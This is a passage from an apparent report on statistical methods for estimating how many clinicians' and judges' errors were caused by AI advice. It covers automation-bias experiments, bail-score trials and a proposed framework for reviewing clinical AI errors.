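The range becomes more useful when the hospital looks only at cases where the AI's output was wrong. Suppose a trial has 100 such cases in each group. Doctors who see the wrong output make 60 errors, and doctors who don't see it make 35. At least 25 of the 60 errors (42%) are then AI-influenced. The maximum is the smaller of the 60 errors and the 65 cases that doctors got right without seeing the output, so all 60 errors could be AI-influenced.

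To make this comparison, the hospital has to log the AI's output even in the cases where doctors don't see it. Suppose the AI was right in another 900 cases per group, and doctors made 45 errors in those cases with its help and 180 without it. In total, they made 105 errors with the AI and 215 without it. From these totals alone, the hospital could tell that the AI roughly halved the error rate, but not that it caused any errors. With the log, the hospital could work out that the AI caused at least 25.

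These limits assume that the error rates are exact. With only 100 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 25 runs from about 12 to 38, so the minimum is uncertain.

Courts have used a similar calculation to decide whether a drug or chemical probably caused someone's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often required the exposed group's risk to be more than twice the unexposed group's. If the groups don't otherwise differ, a ratio above two guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, which meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". The ratio in the example is only 60/35, or 1.7, but the probability of necessity could still be anywhere from 42% to 100%. A ratio below two therefore doesn't show that the AI probably made no difference.

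### Using what is known about each case

Kallus narrows the range further by grouping similar cases, calculating the limits within each group and combining the results. If *a*(*x*) and *u*(*x*) are the error rates for cases of type *x*, the minimum is the average of max(0, *a*(*x*) − *u*(*x*)) over all cases, and the maximum is the average of min(*a*(*x*), 1 − *u*(*x*)).

Suppose that half of the 100 cases with wrong advice involve subtle tumours and half involve obvious ones:

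| Cases with wrong advice | Errors when doctors see it | Errors when they don't | AI-influenced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 subtle tumours | 48 | 30 | 18 to 20 |
| 50 obvious tumours | 12 | 5 | 7 to 12 |
| All 100, added up | 60 | 35 | 25 to 32 |

Before the split, the range was 25 to 60. The maximum falls because doctors working alone would find only 20 of the 50 subtle tumours, so the AI can't have caused more than 20 errors in that group. The minimum stays at 25 because wrong advice raises the error rate for both kinds of tumour. It would rise only if the AI raised the error rate in one group and lowered it in another, as happened when the hospital separated wrong advice from right advice.

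The characteristics must be ones that seeing the AI's output can't change, such as tumour size or the doctor's years of experience. Reading time would not work, because seeing the output may have made the doctor read faster.

Kallus proves that even unlimited data give the exact AI-influenced share only if, within each group of similar cases, people are always right or always wrong, either with the AI or without it. For example, if every doctor working alone found every obvious tumour, then every obvious tumour missed with the AI would be an AI-influenced error. Experts disagree too much for such consistency to be common. Very small groups also give unreliable error rates, although Kallus's method for estimating the limits on the share errs towards too wide a range when those rates are inaccurate.

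Other statisticians have narrowed the range of possible values for the probability of necessity in similar ways. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses measured characteristics of the people studied, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of what causes what.

### Does wrong advice ever help?

The range narrows to a single number if we assume monotonicity, which here means that wrong advice never leads anyone to a right answer they would have missed alone. Then *h* equals *a* − *u*, so in the example 25 of the 60 errors would be AI-influenced and 35 would be independent.

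The assumption makes sense only for cases where the AI was wrong. It is false for the full set of cases, because a useful AI corrects many human errors. Applying it to the cancer figures as a whole would give 40 − 55, or −15, AI-influenced misses.

When only two answers are possible, there is a decent argument that wrong advice won't correct a mistake someone would have made alone. A doctor who would have wrongly said "no cancer" has no obvious reason to change her mind when the AI says the same. But people do more with advice than accept or ignore it. Lehner and Yeo's simulations allow for cases in which the AI is wrong but its explanation leads the user to the right answer. For instance, the software might mark a spot on a scan as harmless, and the doctor, who would otherwise have passed over it, might look closely and recognise a tumour. A doctor who distrusts the software might also take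 its "no cancer" as a reason to look again. With more than two possible answers, an obviously silly suggestion could make someone reconsider their own mistake.

People are also inconsistent. A tired radiologist might miss a tumour in the afternoon that she would have seen in the morning. Almost any change to her routine, including a wrong suggestion on the screen, could affect which cases she gets right. For these reasons, strict monotonicity probably fails at least occasionally in any large set of human decisions.

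How much this matters depends on *r*, the rate at which wrong advice rescues decisions. In general,

*h* = *a* − *u* + *r*.

If wrong advice prevented errors in five of the 100 decisions, 30 of the 60 errors would be AI-influenced instead of 25. The calculation therefore undercounts AI-influenced errors when monotonicity fails. Sampling error aside, an organisation can safely report "at least 25", but reporting exactly 25 is risky.

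Data can disprove monotonicity but can't prove it. If people in any group of cases make fewer errors with wrong advice than without it, by more than chance would explain, then the wrong advice must have prevented some errors. If they make more errors, the advice may still have prevented some while causing a larger number. A more direct check is to have some people answer before they see the advice, then count how many switch from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing wrong advice, allowing for those who would have switched on a second look anyway.

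*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) considers conditional independence as an alternative to monotonicity. Here it would mean that, among similar cases, whether a person would be wrong alone is unrelated to whether they are wrong with the AI. The example would then have 100 × 0.60 × 0.65, or 39, AI-influenced errors. This assumption is also difficult to accept, because a case that a doctor would get wrong alone is usually one she is more likely to get wrong when the AI is wrong too. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice, and mentions a weaker one, that the two outcomes are positively correlated. For human errors, this seems much the easiest of the three to defend. It makes 39 the maximum, so between 25 and 39 of the 60 errors (42% to 65%) would be AI-influenced.

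### Tools that restrict the choice

Monotonicity is more believable for software that gives an expert a shortlist and requires her to choose from it. Straitouri and colleagues assume that a shorter list never hurts as long as the right answer is still on it, so an expert who would pick the right answer from all 16 options would also pick it from four. Under this assumption, the shortlist causes an error only when the expert would have been right alone and the right answer isn't on the list.

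A hospital could count those cases before anyone used the system. It would need only the experts' unaided answers, the correct answers and the lists the software would have shown. Suppose experts working alone get 800 of 1,000 cases right. If the list leaves out the correct answer in 50 cases, including 20 that the experts would have got right, the system would cause 20 errors.

Nobody can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done with a different list. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also use a weaker version, which requires only that experts as a group do at least as well with a shorter list that contains the right answer. Researchers can test this version in an experiment, but it allows a shorter list to confuse some experts who would have been right, provided that it helps at least as many who would have been wrong. In the example, experts working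 alone would get 170 cases wrong in which the correct answer is on the list. The list could correct at most 170 of these errors, so it could also cause at most 170 new ones. The total number of AI-influenced errors is then between 20 and 190. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide in their own data too.

They tested the method on people's attempts to identify objects in distorted images, including 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used shortlists. Assuming the stronger version of monotonicity, they estimated that every setting that removed options caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a limit of one spoiled decision in 100. An organisation that chooses the most accurate setting may therefore accept more AI-influenced errors than it would with a slightly less accurate one.

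None of this applies to ordinary advice, because a doctor who is free to reject a wrong suggestion might not follow it.

### When the right answer is known only for some decisions

The examples so far have assumed that someone eventually learns the right answer in every case, but often the decision itself prevents this. A judge who keeps a person in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

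Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) encountered it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Soon after an arrest, a judge there can release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or demand cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, together with a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The records therefore contain the recommendation for both groups, as in the silent log example.

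Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They count a signature bond as an error if the person then misbehaves, for instance by committing a new crime, and cash bail as an error if the person would not have misbehaved on a signature bond. The court can observe the first kind of error but not the second.

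Randomisation offers a way round this. Because chance assigned the cases, both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would behave if released. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or unnecessary bail. If the judge correctly releases fewer of them in one group, the rest must have received unnecessary bail:

unnecessary bail with scores − unnecessary bail without = correct releases without − correct releases with.

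Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes illustrate this. Without the scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people, of whom 211 committed a new crime and 494 didn't. With the scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 people, of whom 202 committed a new crime and 503 didn't. The rate of wrongful releases fell by 1.07 percentage points. Correct releases rose by 0.67 points, so unnecessary bail must have fallen by the same amount. The total error rate therefore fell by 1.74 points, although nobody knows what it was without the scores.

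That fall is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues did a more careful analysis and found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

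The scores can influence decisions without changing the overall error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% when it was visible, so the scores must have changed at least 5.6% of decisions. With only two options, each changed decision went either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If changes from wrong to right exceeded changes from right to wrong by only 1.74 percentage points, then at least (5.6 − 1.74) / 2, or about 2%, of all decisions were AI-influenced errors with respect to new crimes. The sampling error is too large to exclude zero, but the calculation shows how recording the recommendation in both groups can help detect errors that a comparison of overall error rates would miss. Imai and colleagues also found some suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with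 high risk scores, effects that could offset each other in the overall comparison.

Cancer screening has the reverse problem. When a radiologist calls a patient back, a biopsy shows whether there was a tumour, so the hospital soon learns of false alarms. Misses may take years to appear. But if the radiologists in a randomised trial find ten more cancers per 10,000 patients with the AI than without it, they must have missed ten fewer. The hospital then knows the difference between the two miss rates but neither rate. It can calculate the minimum number of AI-influenced misses from the difference, but the maximum stays uncertain because it depends on the rates themselves.

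The method also requires that the scores affect what happens only through the judge's decision. This requirement might fail if the judge told people that a computer had rated them as dangerous, and this changed how they behaved. Seeing the scores in one case also must not affect the judge's decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more credible, but it is still a demanding condition for a judge who alternates between cases with and without scores, because there is evidence that people can carry over what they learn from an AI to their unaided work.

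### When people choose whether to use the AI

In most workplaces, staff choose when to consult the AI instead of being assigned to use it at random. Suppose doctors use it in 400 of 1,000 cases and make 80 errors, a rate of 20%. They decide the other 600 cases alone and make 60 errors, a rate of 10%. Some or all of the difference may arise because the doctors consult the AI about their hardest cases, where they would have made many errors anyway. This is confounding, in which something that affects whether people use the AI also affects whether they make errors.

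Such data establish very little without further assumptions. If the doctors had used the AI for everyone, they would have made between 80 and 680 errors, because we don't know how it would have affected the other 600 cases. If they had never used it, they would have made between 60 and 460. The AI could therefore have lowered the error rate by as much as 38 percentage points or raised it by as much as 62. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) shows that this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

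A plausible assumption can narrow the range. If the cases in which doctors consulted the AI were at least as hard as the others, the simple comparison exaggerates the harm, and the AI raises the error rate by at most 10 points. The range is then −38 to +10, which rules out the largest increases in the error rate but still doesn't show whether the AI does more harm than good.

Analysts can also ask how strong the confounding would have to be to explain the whole difference. Richardson and colleagues describe a simple version with one hidden factor, which here could be whether a case is hard. The distortion equals the increase in the error rate for hard cases multiplied by the difference in the share of hard cases between decisions made with and without the AI. Suppose the error rate is 25 percentage points higher for hard cases, which make up 70% of the cases in which doctors used the AI and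 30% of the rest. The distortion is then 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 points, which would account for the entire difference. Experienced doctors could judge whether those figures are realistic, preferably before they know which answer would serve their interests.

Better still, the hospital can add a small randomised trial to its everyday records. Suppose it makes the AI unavailable for a random sample of cases and finds that doctors working alone have an error rate of 10%. Without the AI, they would make about 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but they made 140 when they could choose whether to use it. The 60 errors in cases where they didn't use the AI would have happened anyway, so the 40 extra errors must be among the 80 they made with it. At least half of those 80 are therefore AI-influenced. If the trial had instead found an unaided error rate of 14%, there would be no extra errors, and the minimum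 AI-influenced share would be zero.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a painkiller to show how much this combination can add. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. On its own, the trial shows only that the drug caused at least an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. In everyday use, patients choose for themselves and the terminally ill avoid the drug, so two of 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, the trial suggests that 28 would have died. The non-users already account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, which means it caused all the deaths among users.

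This example uses numbers chosen to produce a striking result, and real data will rarely be so clear. The calculation also works only if the trial and the everyday records cover the same kinds of cases. If a hospital runs its trial in one department with keen volunteers and takes its everyday records from its other departments, the 40 extra errors could come from differences between the doctors rather than from the AI.

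## Experiments that give people wrong advice

To calculate a useful minimum for the share of errors an AI caused, an organisation needs to compare people's decisions with and without the AI's advice in cases where the AI was wrong. A workplace with a good AI has few such cases and may not recognise them until much later. Researchers can create as many as they need by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

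### How the design works

The basic design has four steps:

1. Choose cases with known right answers.
2. Prepare wrong advice for some of them, either by altering the AI's output or by picking cases that a real system got wrong.
3. Decide at random who sees the wrong advice on which cases.
4. Compare the error rate with that of people who decide the same cases without AI.

In a small Japanese experiment from 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read 16 descriptions based on real patients. Eleven of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each patient. For eight patients, the list left out the correct diagnosis. With groups this small, one or two very good physicians could distort the comparison. Lyell and colleagues avoided this problem in their prescribing experiment by having every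 student work with correct alerts, with faulty alerts and with no alerts. They randomly assigned the scenarios to these three conditions.

Researchers isolate commission errors by putting a false warning on a safe drug and comparing how often people drop it with how often they drop it when no software is running. They isolate omission errors by leaving a dangerous drug without a warning and comparing how often people prescribe it with and without the software running. Nobody sees a warning about the dangerous drug in either condition, so any difference should come from people's belief that software is checking their work.

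Some experiments compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, which exaggerates the harm. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios with faulty alerts and 8.3% with correct ones, a gap of 69.5 percentage points. The faulty alerts added only 28.7 points of that gap, because students often missed the drug even without alerts. The other 40.8 points are errors that correct alerts would have prevented.

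An experiment also has to include some wrong advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 physicians in Turkey to judge 20 chest X-rays before and after seeing an AI's output. The study used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so it could measure how often the AI helped physicians notice a collapsed lung but not how often the AI's mistakes would mislead them.

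### Experiments with an unaided comparison

Lyell and colleagues published their experiment in 2017, when prescribing software gave short warnings instead of written arguments. Half of the scenarios with alerts had faulty alerts. The students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7.4% when they had no software. These errors and omission errors, in which students missed a problem the software had failed to flag, both increased significantly at every level of difficulty. However, each faulty scenario contained both a missing warning and a false one. A student who had dealt with the false warning may have assumed she had found the scenario's only problem, so the false warning could have caused some of the extra omission errors.

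*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested 457 clinicians on patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians judged two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions. Systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the unaided baseline, so at least 11 of every 100 judgements made with biased advice were AI-influenced errors. The clinicians always made the unaided judgements first, so tiredness or practice might have affected the figure.

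AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a British experiment from July 2026 that used the real mistakes of a commercial product. Ten specialists read 60 mammograms alone and again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers had selected the mammograms so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them, missing a cancer on 14 and marking something harmless on the other 14. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to cover the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. Where the AI missed the cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% (p = 0.002).

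With language models, wrong advice now comes in fluent answers that often cite sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own. CORA ran on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and the researchers didn't plant any of its errors.

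Across the 736 decisions, physicians were right both times in 498 and wrong both times in 105. They corrected 110 wrong first answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. These are measured equivalents of the invented counts in Lehner and Yeo's matrix, with the first answer as a proxy for the unaided decision. The error rate fell from 29% to 17%, and 23 of the 128 final errors (18%) replaced a right first answer.

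The published counts also make it possible to isolate the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. In 44 of these, the physician's first answer was also wrong. In the other 48, the first answer was right, but physicians abandoned it in 17. Physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong first answers, since all 110 of their corrections came in cases where CORA was right. This leaves 61 errors in decisions with wrong advice. If the first answers show what physicians would have decided alone, 17 of these errors (28%) were AI-influenced.

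The minimum AI-influenced share is the increase in the error rate divided by the error rate with wrong advice:

| Task and wrong advice | Errors without AI | Errors with wrong advice | Minimum AI-influenced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing: no warning for a dangerous drug | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 / 77.8 = 37% |
| Prescribing: false warning for a safe drug | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 / 64.3 = 88% |
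| Mammograms: AI missed the cancer | 29% | 61% | 32 / 61 = 52% |
| Mammograms: AI marked something harmless | 79% | 61% | 0% |
| Skin questions: AI gave a wrong answer | 47.8% | 66.3% | 18.5 / 66.3 = 28% |

The mammogram figures are rough because they come from median readers. The dermatology figure is based on only 61 errors, and its simple 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 40%. The true interval is probably wider because each physician contributed several answers.

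In the prescribing experiment, an investigator could attribute commission errors to the alerts much more confidently than omission errors. Students seldom withheld a safe drug without a reason, so when they withheld one after a false warning, the warning was very probably the cause. But students working alone caught the dangerous drug only 50.9% of the time, so at most 65% of the omission errors made with faulty alerts could be AI-influenced.

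The zero for false alarms on mammograms is surprising. When the AI marked something harmless, readers raised fewer false alarms than they had alone (p = 0.004). If the AI caused this, its wrong marks must have prevented some errors, which violates monotonicity. One possible reason is that readers took low suspicion scores as reassurance, since the product marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when reading alone and two did with the AI.

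But the reading with AI always came second. If the readers had become less willing to call women back by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms even without the AI. Eye tracking gives some evidence that the AI was responsible. Where the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often than in the first reading, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. A stronger test would have half the readers start with the AI.

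The dermatology experiment was more consistent with monotonicity. None of the 44 wrong first answers became right after wrong advice, though 44 is too few to rule out that this occasionally happens. Physicians also abandoned right answers for other reasons, changing six of the 473 that CORA had agreed with. At that rate, random changes of mind would account for fewer than one of the 17 right answers abandoned after wrong advice.

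### Experiments that compare wrong advice with right advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

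Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the minimum share of errors that were AI-influenced depends on a guess about the radiologists' unaided error rate. Inexperienced radiologists were wrong 80.2% of the time with wrong suggestions and 20.3% of the time with right ones. If their unaided error rate would also have been 20.3%, at least 75% of their errors with wrong suggestions were AI-influenced. But right suggestions probably helped them, so their unaided rate would probably have been higher. If it would have been 40%, the minimum falls to 50%.

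*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* has the same limitation. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations, while the other half received recommendations without errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations.

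Physicians who received the errors chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). This average includes the three cases with sound advice, so if both groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three cases with faulty advice was about twice as large. Some of that difference still reflects help to the second group rather than harm to the first.

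### What makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The readers in the 2026 mammography experiment had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their detection rate fell by 32 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

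The same review reports that people defer more when the AI's output is harder to check. Lyell and colleagues found no such effect when they increased the number of facts in a scenario from six to 17, or when they interrupted students by asking them to calculate a dose. Perhaps checking stayed easy because students could look up any drug in the built-in reference, even in the longer scenarios. A single interruption is also less disruptive than working on a hospital ward. None of these experiments varied the time available, so they don't show how much worse the problem gets when people are in a hurry.

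Explanations have mixed effects. Some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see that the biased AI relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this did not help them recover from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers either, although the estimates are extremely imprecise. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies of explanations or displayed uncertainty. These features improved understanding and accuracy in 38 studies, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance, and some studies found both.

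*Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws a more useful rule from earlier research, that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem alone. Citations should make checking easier, but they can also make a wrong answer convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The citations may explain only part of this difference, because the researchers didn't assign them at random and a physician already persuaded by the answer might rate its sources more generously.

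Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice by changing only the explanation. In ten cases, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* attached shuffled, faulty explanations to an AI's proposed doses without telling the physicians.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But the dermatology physicians had all committed to an answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. However, overall results like these, and those of Tejeda and colleagues, can hide opposite effects when the advice is right and when it is wrong. A better test would randomise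 whether people decide before or after seeing the advice, then compare the two groups' errors when the same advice is wrong.

People may also follow wrong advice regardless of who gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. A hospital that replaced an AI adviser with a human could therefore introduce the same kind of error.

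A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested two cues intended to reduce automation bias. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the separate effect of each is unknown. The traffic light may also work less well outside an experiment, because other models might easily detect an error that researchers inserted but share the mistakes a model makes on its own.

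### Would the same happen at work?

Participants in these experiments know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect its strength. If so, the experiments overstate the bias. Some evidence suggests that people reject more wrong advice at work. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases. The study had no unaided comparison, so it can't show how many of those clinicians would have made the same mistake alone.

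Wrong advice is also much more common in most of these experiments than a hospital would tolerate. It made up half of the advice in the prescribing experiment and 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set. It made up 12.5% in the dermatology experiment, which used errors the AI made on its own. A stronger model would have made fewer errors. On a larger set of similar questions, CORA answered 85.5% correctly with the weakest of five models and 93.0% with GPT-5.

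The experiments may not overstate how often people are misled, because rare errors from a trusted tool may be harder to catch than frequent ones, which put people on their guard. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard specialist in visual search quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. He was talking about tumours, but the same could be true of an AI's mistakes. In the 2026 mammography experiment, 40 of the 60 women had cancer, compared with about 0.4% of women in ordinary North American screening. At that rate, an AI that reports nothing is nearly always right, and a reader has little reason to doubt it.

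Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different quantities. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases. Doctors alone would get 40 of these wrong, and the AI misleads them in 20 of the other 60, so it influenced 20 of their 60 errors. A better AI gives wrong advice in only ten cases. Doctors alone would get four of these wrong, but they trust this AI so much that it misleads them in five of the other six, so it influenced five of their nine errors. In this invented example, the better AI makes the hospital safer overall because it causes a quarter as many errors, but an investigator who finds an error after wrong advice has more reason to suspect the AI.

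Planted errors also differ from natural ones in where they occur. Researchers can put wrong advice on an easy case, where most people would have been right alone, so an error is likely to be AI-influenced. Real systems tend to fail on hard cases. The dermatology physicians' first answers were wrong in 48% of the cases where CORA was wrong, but in only 27% of those where it was right. This overlap leaves fewer right answers for wrong advice to change, which may be one reason that experiment has a lower minimum share than most of the others. On the other hand, a planted error may be so crude that people notice it, whereas the features of a case that lead to a natural AI error can also mislead the doctor.

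Finally, most of these experiments are too short for people to learn where a tool is weak. A radiologist who uses the same software for a year may discover that it marks harmless calcium deposits and start to ignore those marks. She will find it harder to learn what it misses, because she may never hear about cancers they both missed.

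## Reviewing a single case after an error

Trials and experiments can show how often an AI misleads people, but when a patient comes to harm, the hospital has to explain one particular error. Surgeons already do this in morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a case that went badly, work out what contributed to it and change their practice, without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conferences to errors and near misses involving clinical AI. In this version, staff detect an event, fill in a standard form and preserve the evidence. A group from several professions then reviews the case, assigns a correction and checks that someone carries it out. Cases can come from audits, monitoring or staff reports, like the safety reports from the Kenyan clinics that tested AI Consult.

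One of their example cases concerns a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who visits a new primary care doctor. Records from her previous clinic list 10 mg of methotrexate but not how often she takes it. People with arthritis take this drug once a week, and daily doses can kill them. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and she asks for a refill. The doctor consults an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recommends refilling the prescription at 10 mg a day.

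The example ends there. To follow a whole review, suppose the doctor signs the refill, a pharmacist dispenses the tablets, and three weeks later the woman is in hospital with methotrexate poisoning.

### Saving the evidence and putting events in order

The hospital should save the AI's output immediately, because it may be unable to produce the same output again. Suppliers update their models, and an answer can depend on the exact prompt and on settings and instructions that the doctor never sees. Clinicians can't investigate all of this, so Mui and colleagues ask them only for what they are likely to know:

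| Field on the clinician's form | Entry in the methotrexate case (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Case title | Methotrexate daily-versus-weekly dosing error |
| Report source | Clinician report |
| Setting | Primary care, new patient |
| AI tool or model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| User role | Primary care physician |
| Clinical context | Refill for a new patient |
| Prompt or input | Her history, test results and request for a daily refill |
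| Model output | Refill 10 mg daily, with follow-up tests in six weeks |
| Expected safe output | Identify the daily dose as a high-risk error and advise checking it before any refill |
| Observed failure | The AI accepted the daily dose |
| Potential harm | Severe poisoning, possibly death |
| Supporting literature | Published references on the drug |

Investigators then add any technical details they can get, including the software's version and settings, where its data came from, how the hospital approved it for use and how staff actually used it. They also note whether logs exist and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem.

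Mui and colleagues write that clinicians should report the action taken, but none of the form's 12 fields is for what the doctor did or what she thought before she read the AI's answer. Both matter for attribution, so a hospital that adopts the form should add fields for them.

Once the evidence is saved, reviewers can build a timeline. If the doctor typed "10 mg daily" into the prescription before she consulted the AI, the error was probably independent. If she wrote "check frequency with rheumatology" in her notes and deleted it after reading the AI's answer, the AI probably influenced her.

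A timeline also helps reviewers avoid treating a chain of events as one error. Lehner and Yeo describe a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, but then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. In their view, a human driver would not have done that. The first collision would have happened without any AI, so a single verdict on the whole accident would be wrong about part of it.

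### What the AI and the doctor should have done

Reviewers need to establish what the AI should have produced and what the person should have decided. In the methotrexate case, a safe output would have warned about the daily dose, and the right decision was to call the previous clinic before prescribing anything.

An unsafe output doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In another of Mui and colleagues' cases, the AI recommends amoxicillin at "standard dosing" for a child who weighs 17 kg. The safe output would have included a dose, roughly 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day. A doctor who read the vague advice could still have worked out the correct dose. If she got it wrong, reviewers would have to ask whether she would have made the same error without the AI's advice.

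When the AI gives a probability, one case may not be enough to show that its output was wrong. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe a device that reports an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. One in five patients given that probability should not have the disease, so this case doesn't show that the device malfunctioned. If the device reported 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, something would clearly be wrong with it. A reviewer therefore needs the device's results for many similar patients before calling its output an error.

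### Would the doctor have made the error alone?

The AI repeated what was printed on the pill bottle. Without the AI, the doctor would have seen the same bottle and incomplete records, and she might well have signed the refill anyway. If the timeline doesn't show whether the AI influenced her decision, reviewers can look at how she handled earlier methotrexate refills.

The cause is easier to identify in other cases. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, mention a South African legal team whose AI tool produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. Lawyers who do their own research may misread a judgment, but they seldom cite one that doesn't exist. As with false alerts in the prescribing experiment, the unaided error rate is so low that the AI is very probably the cause.

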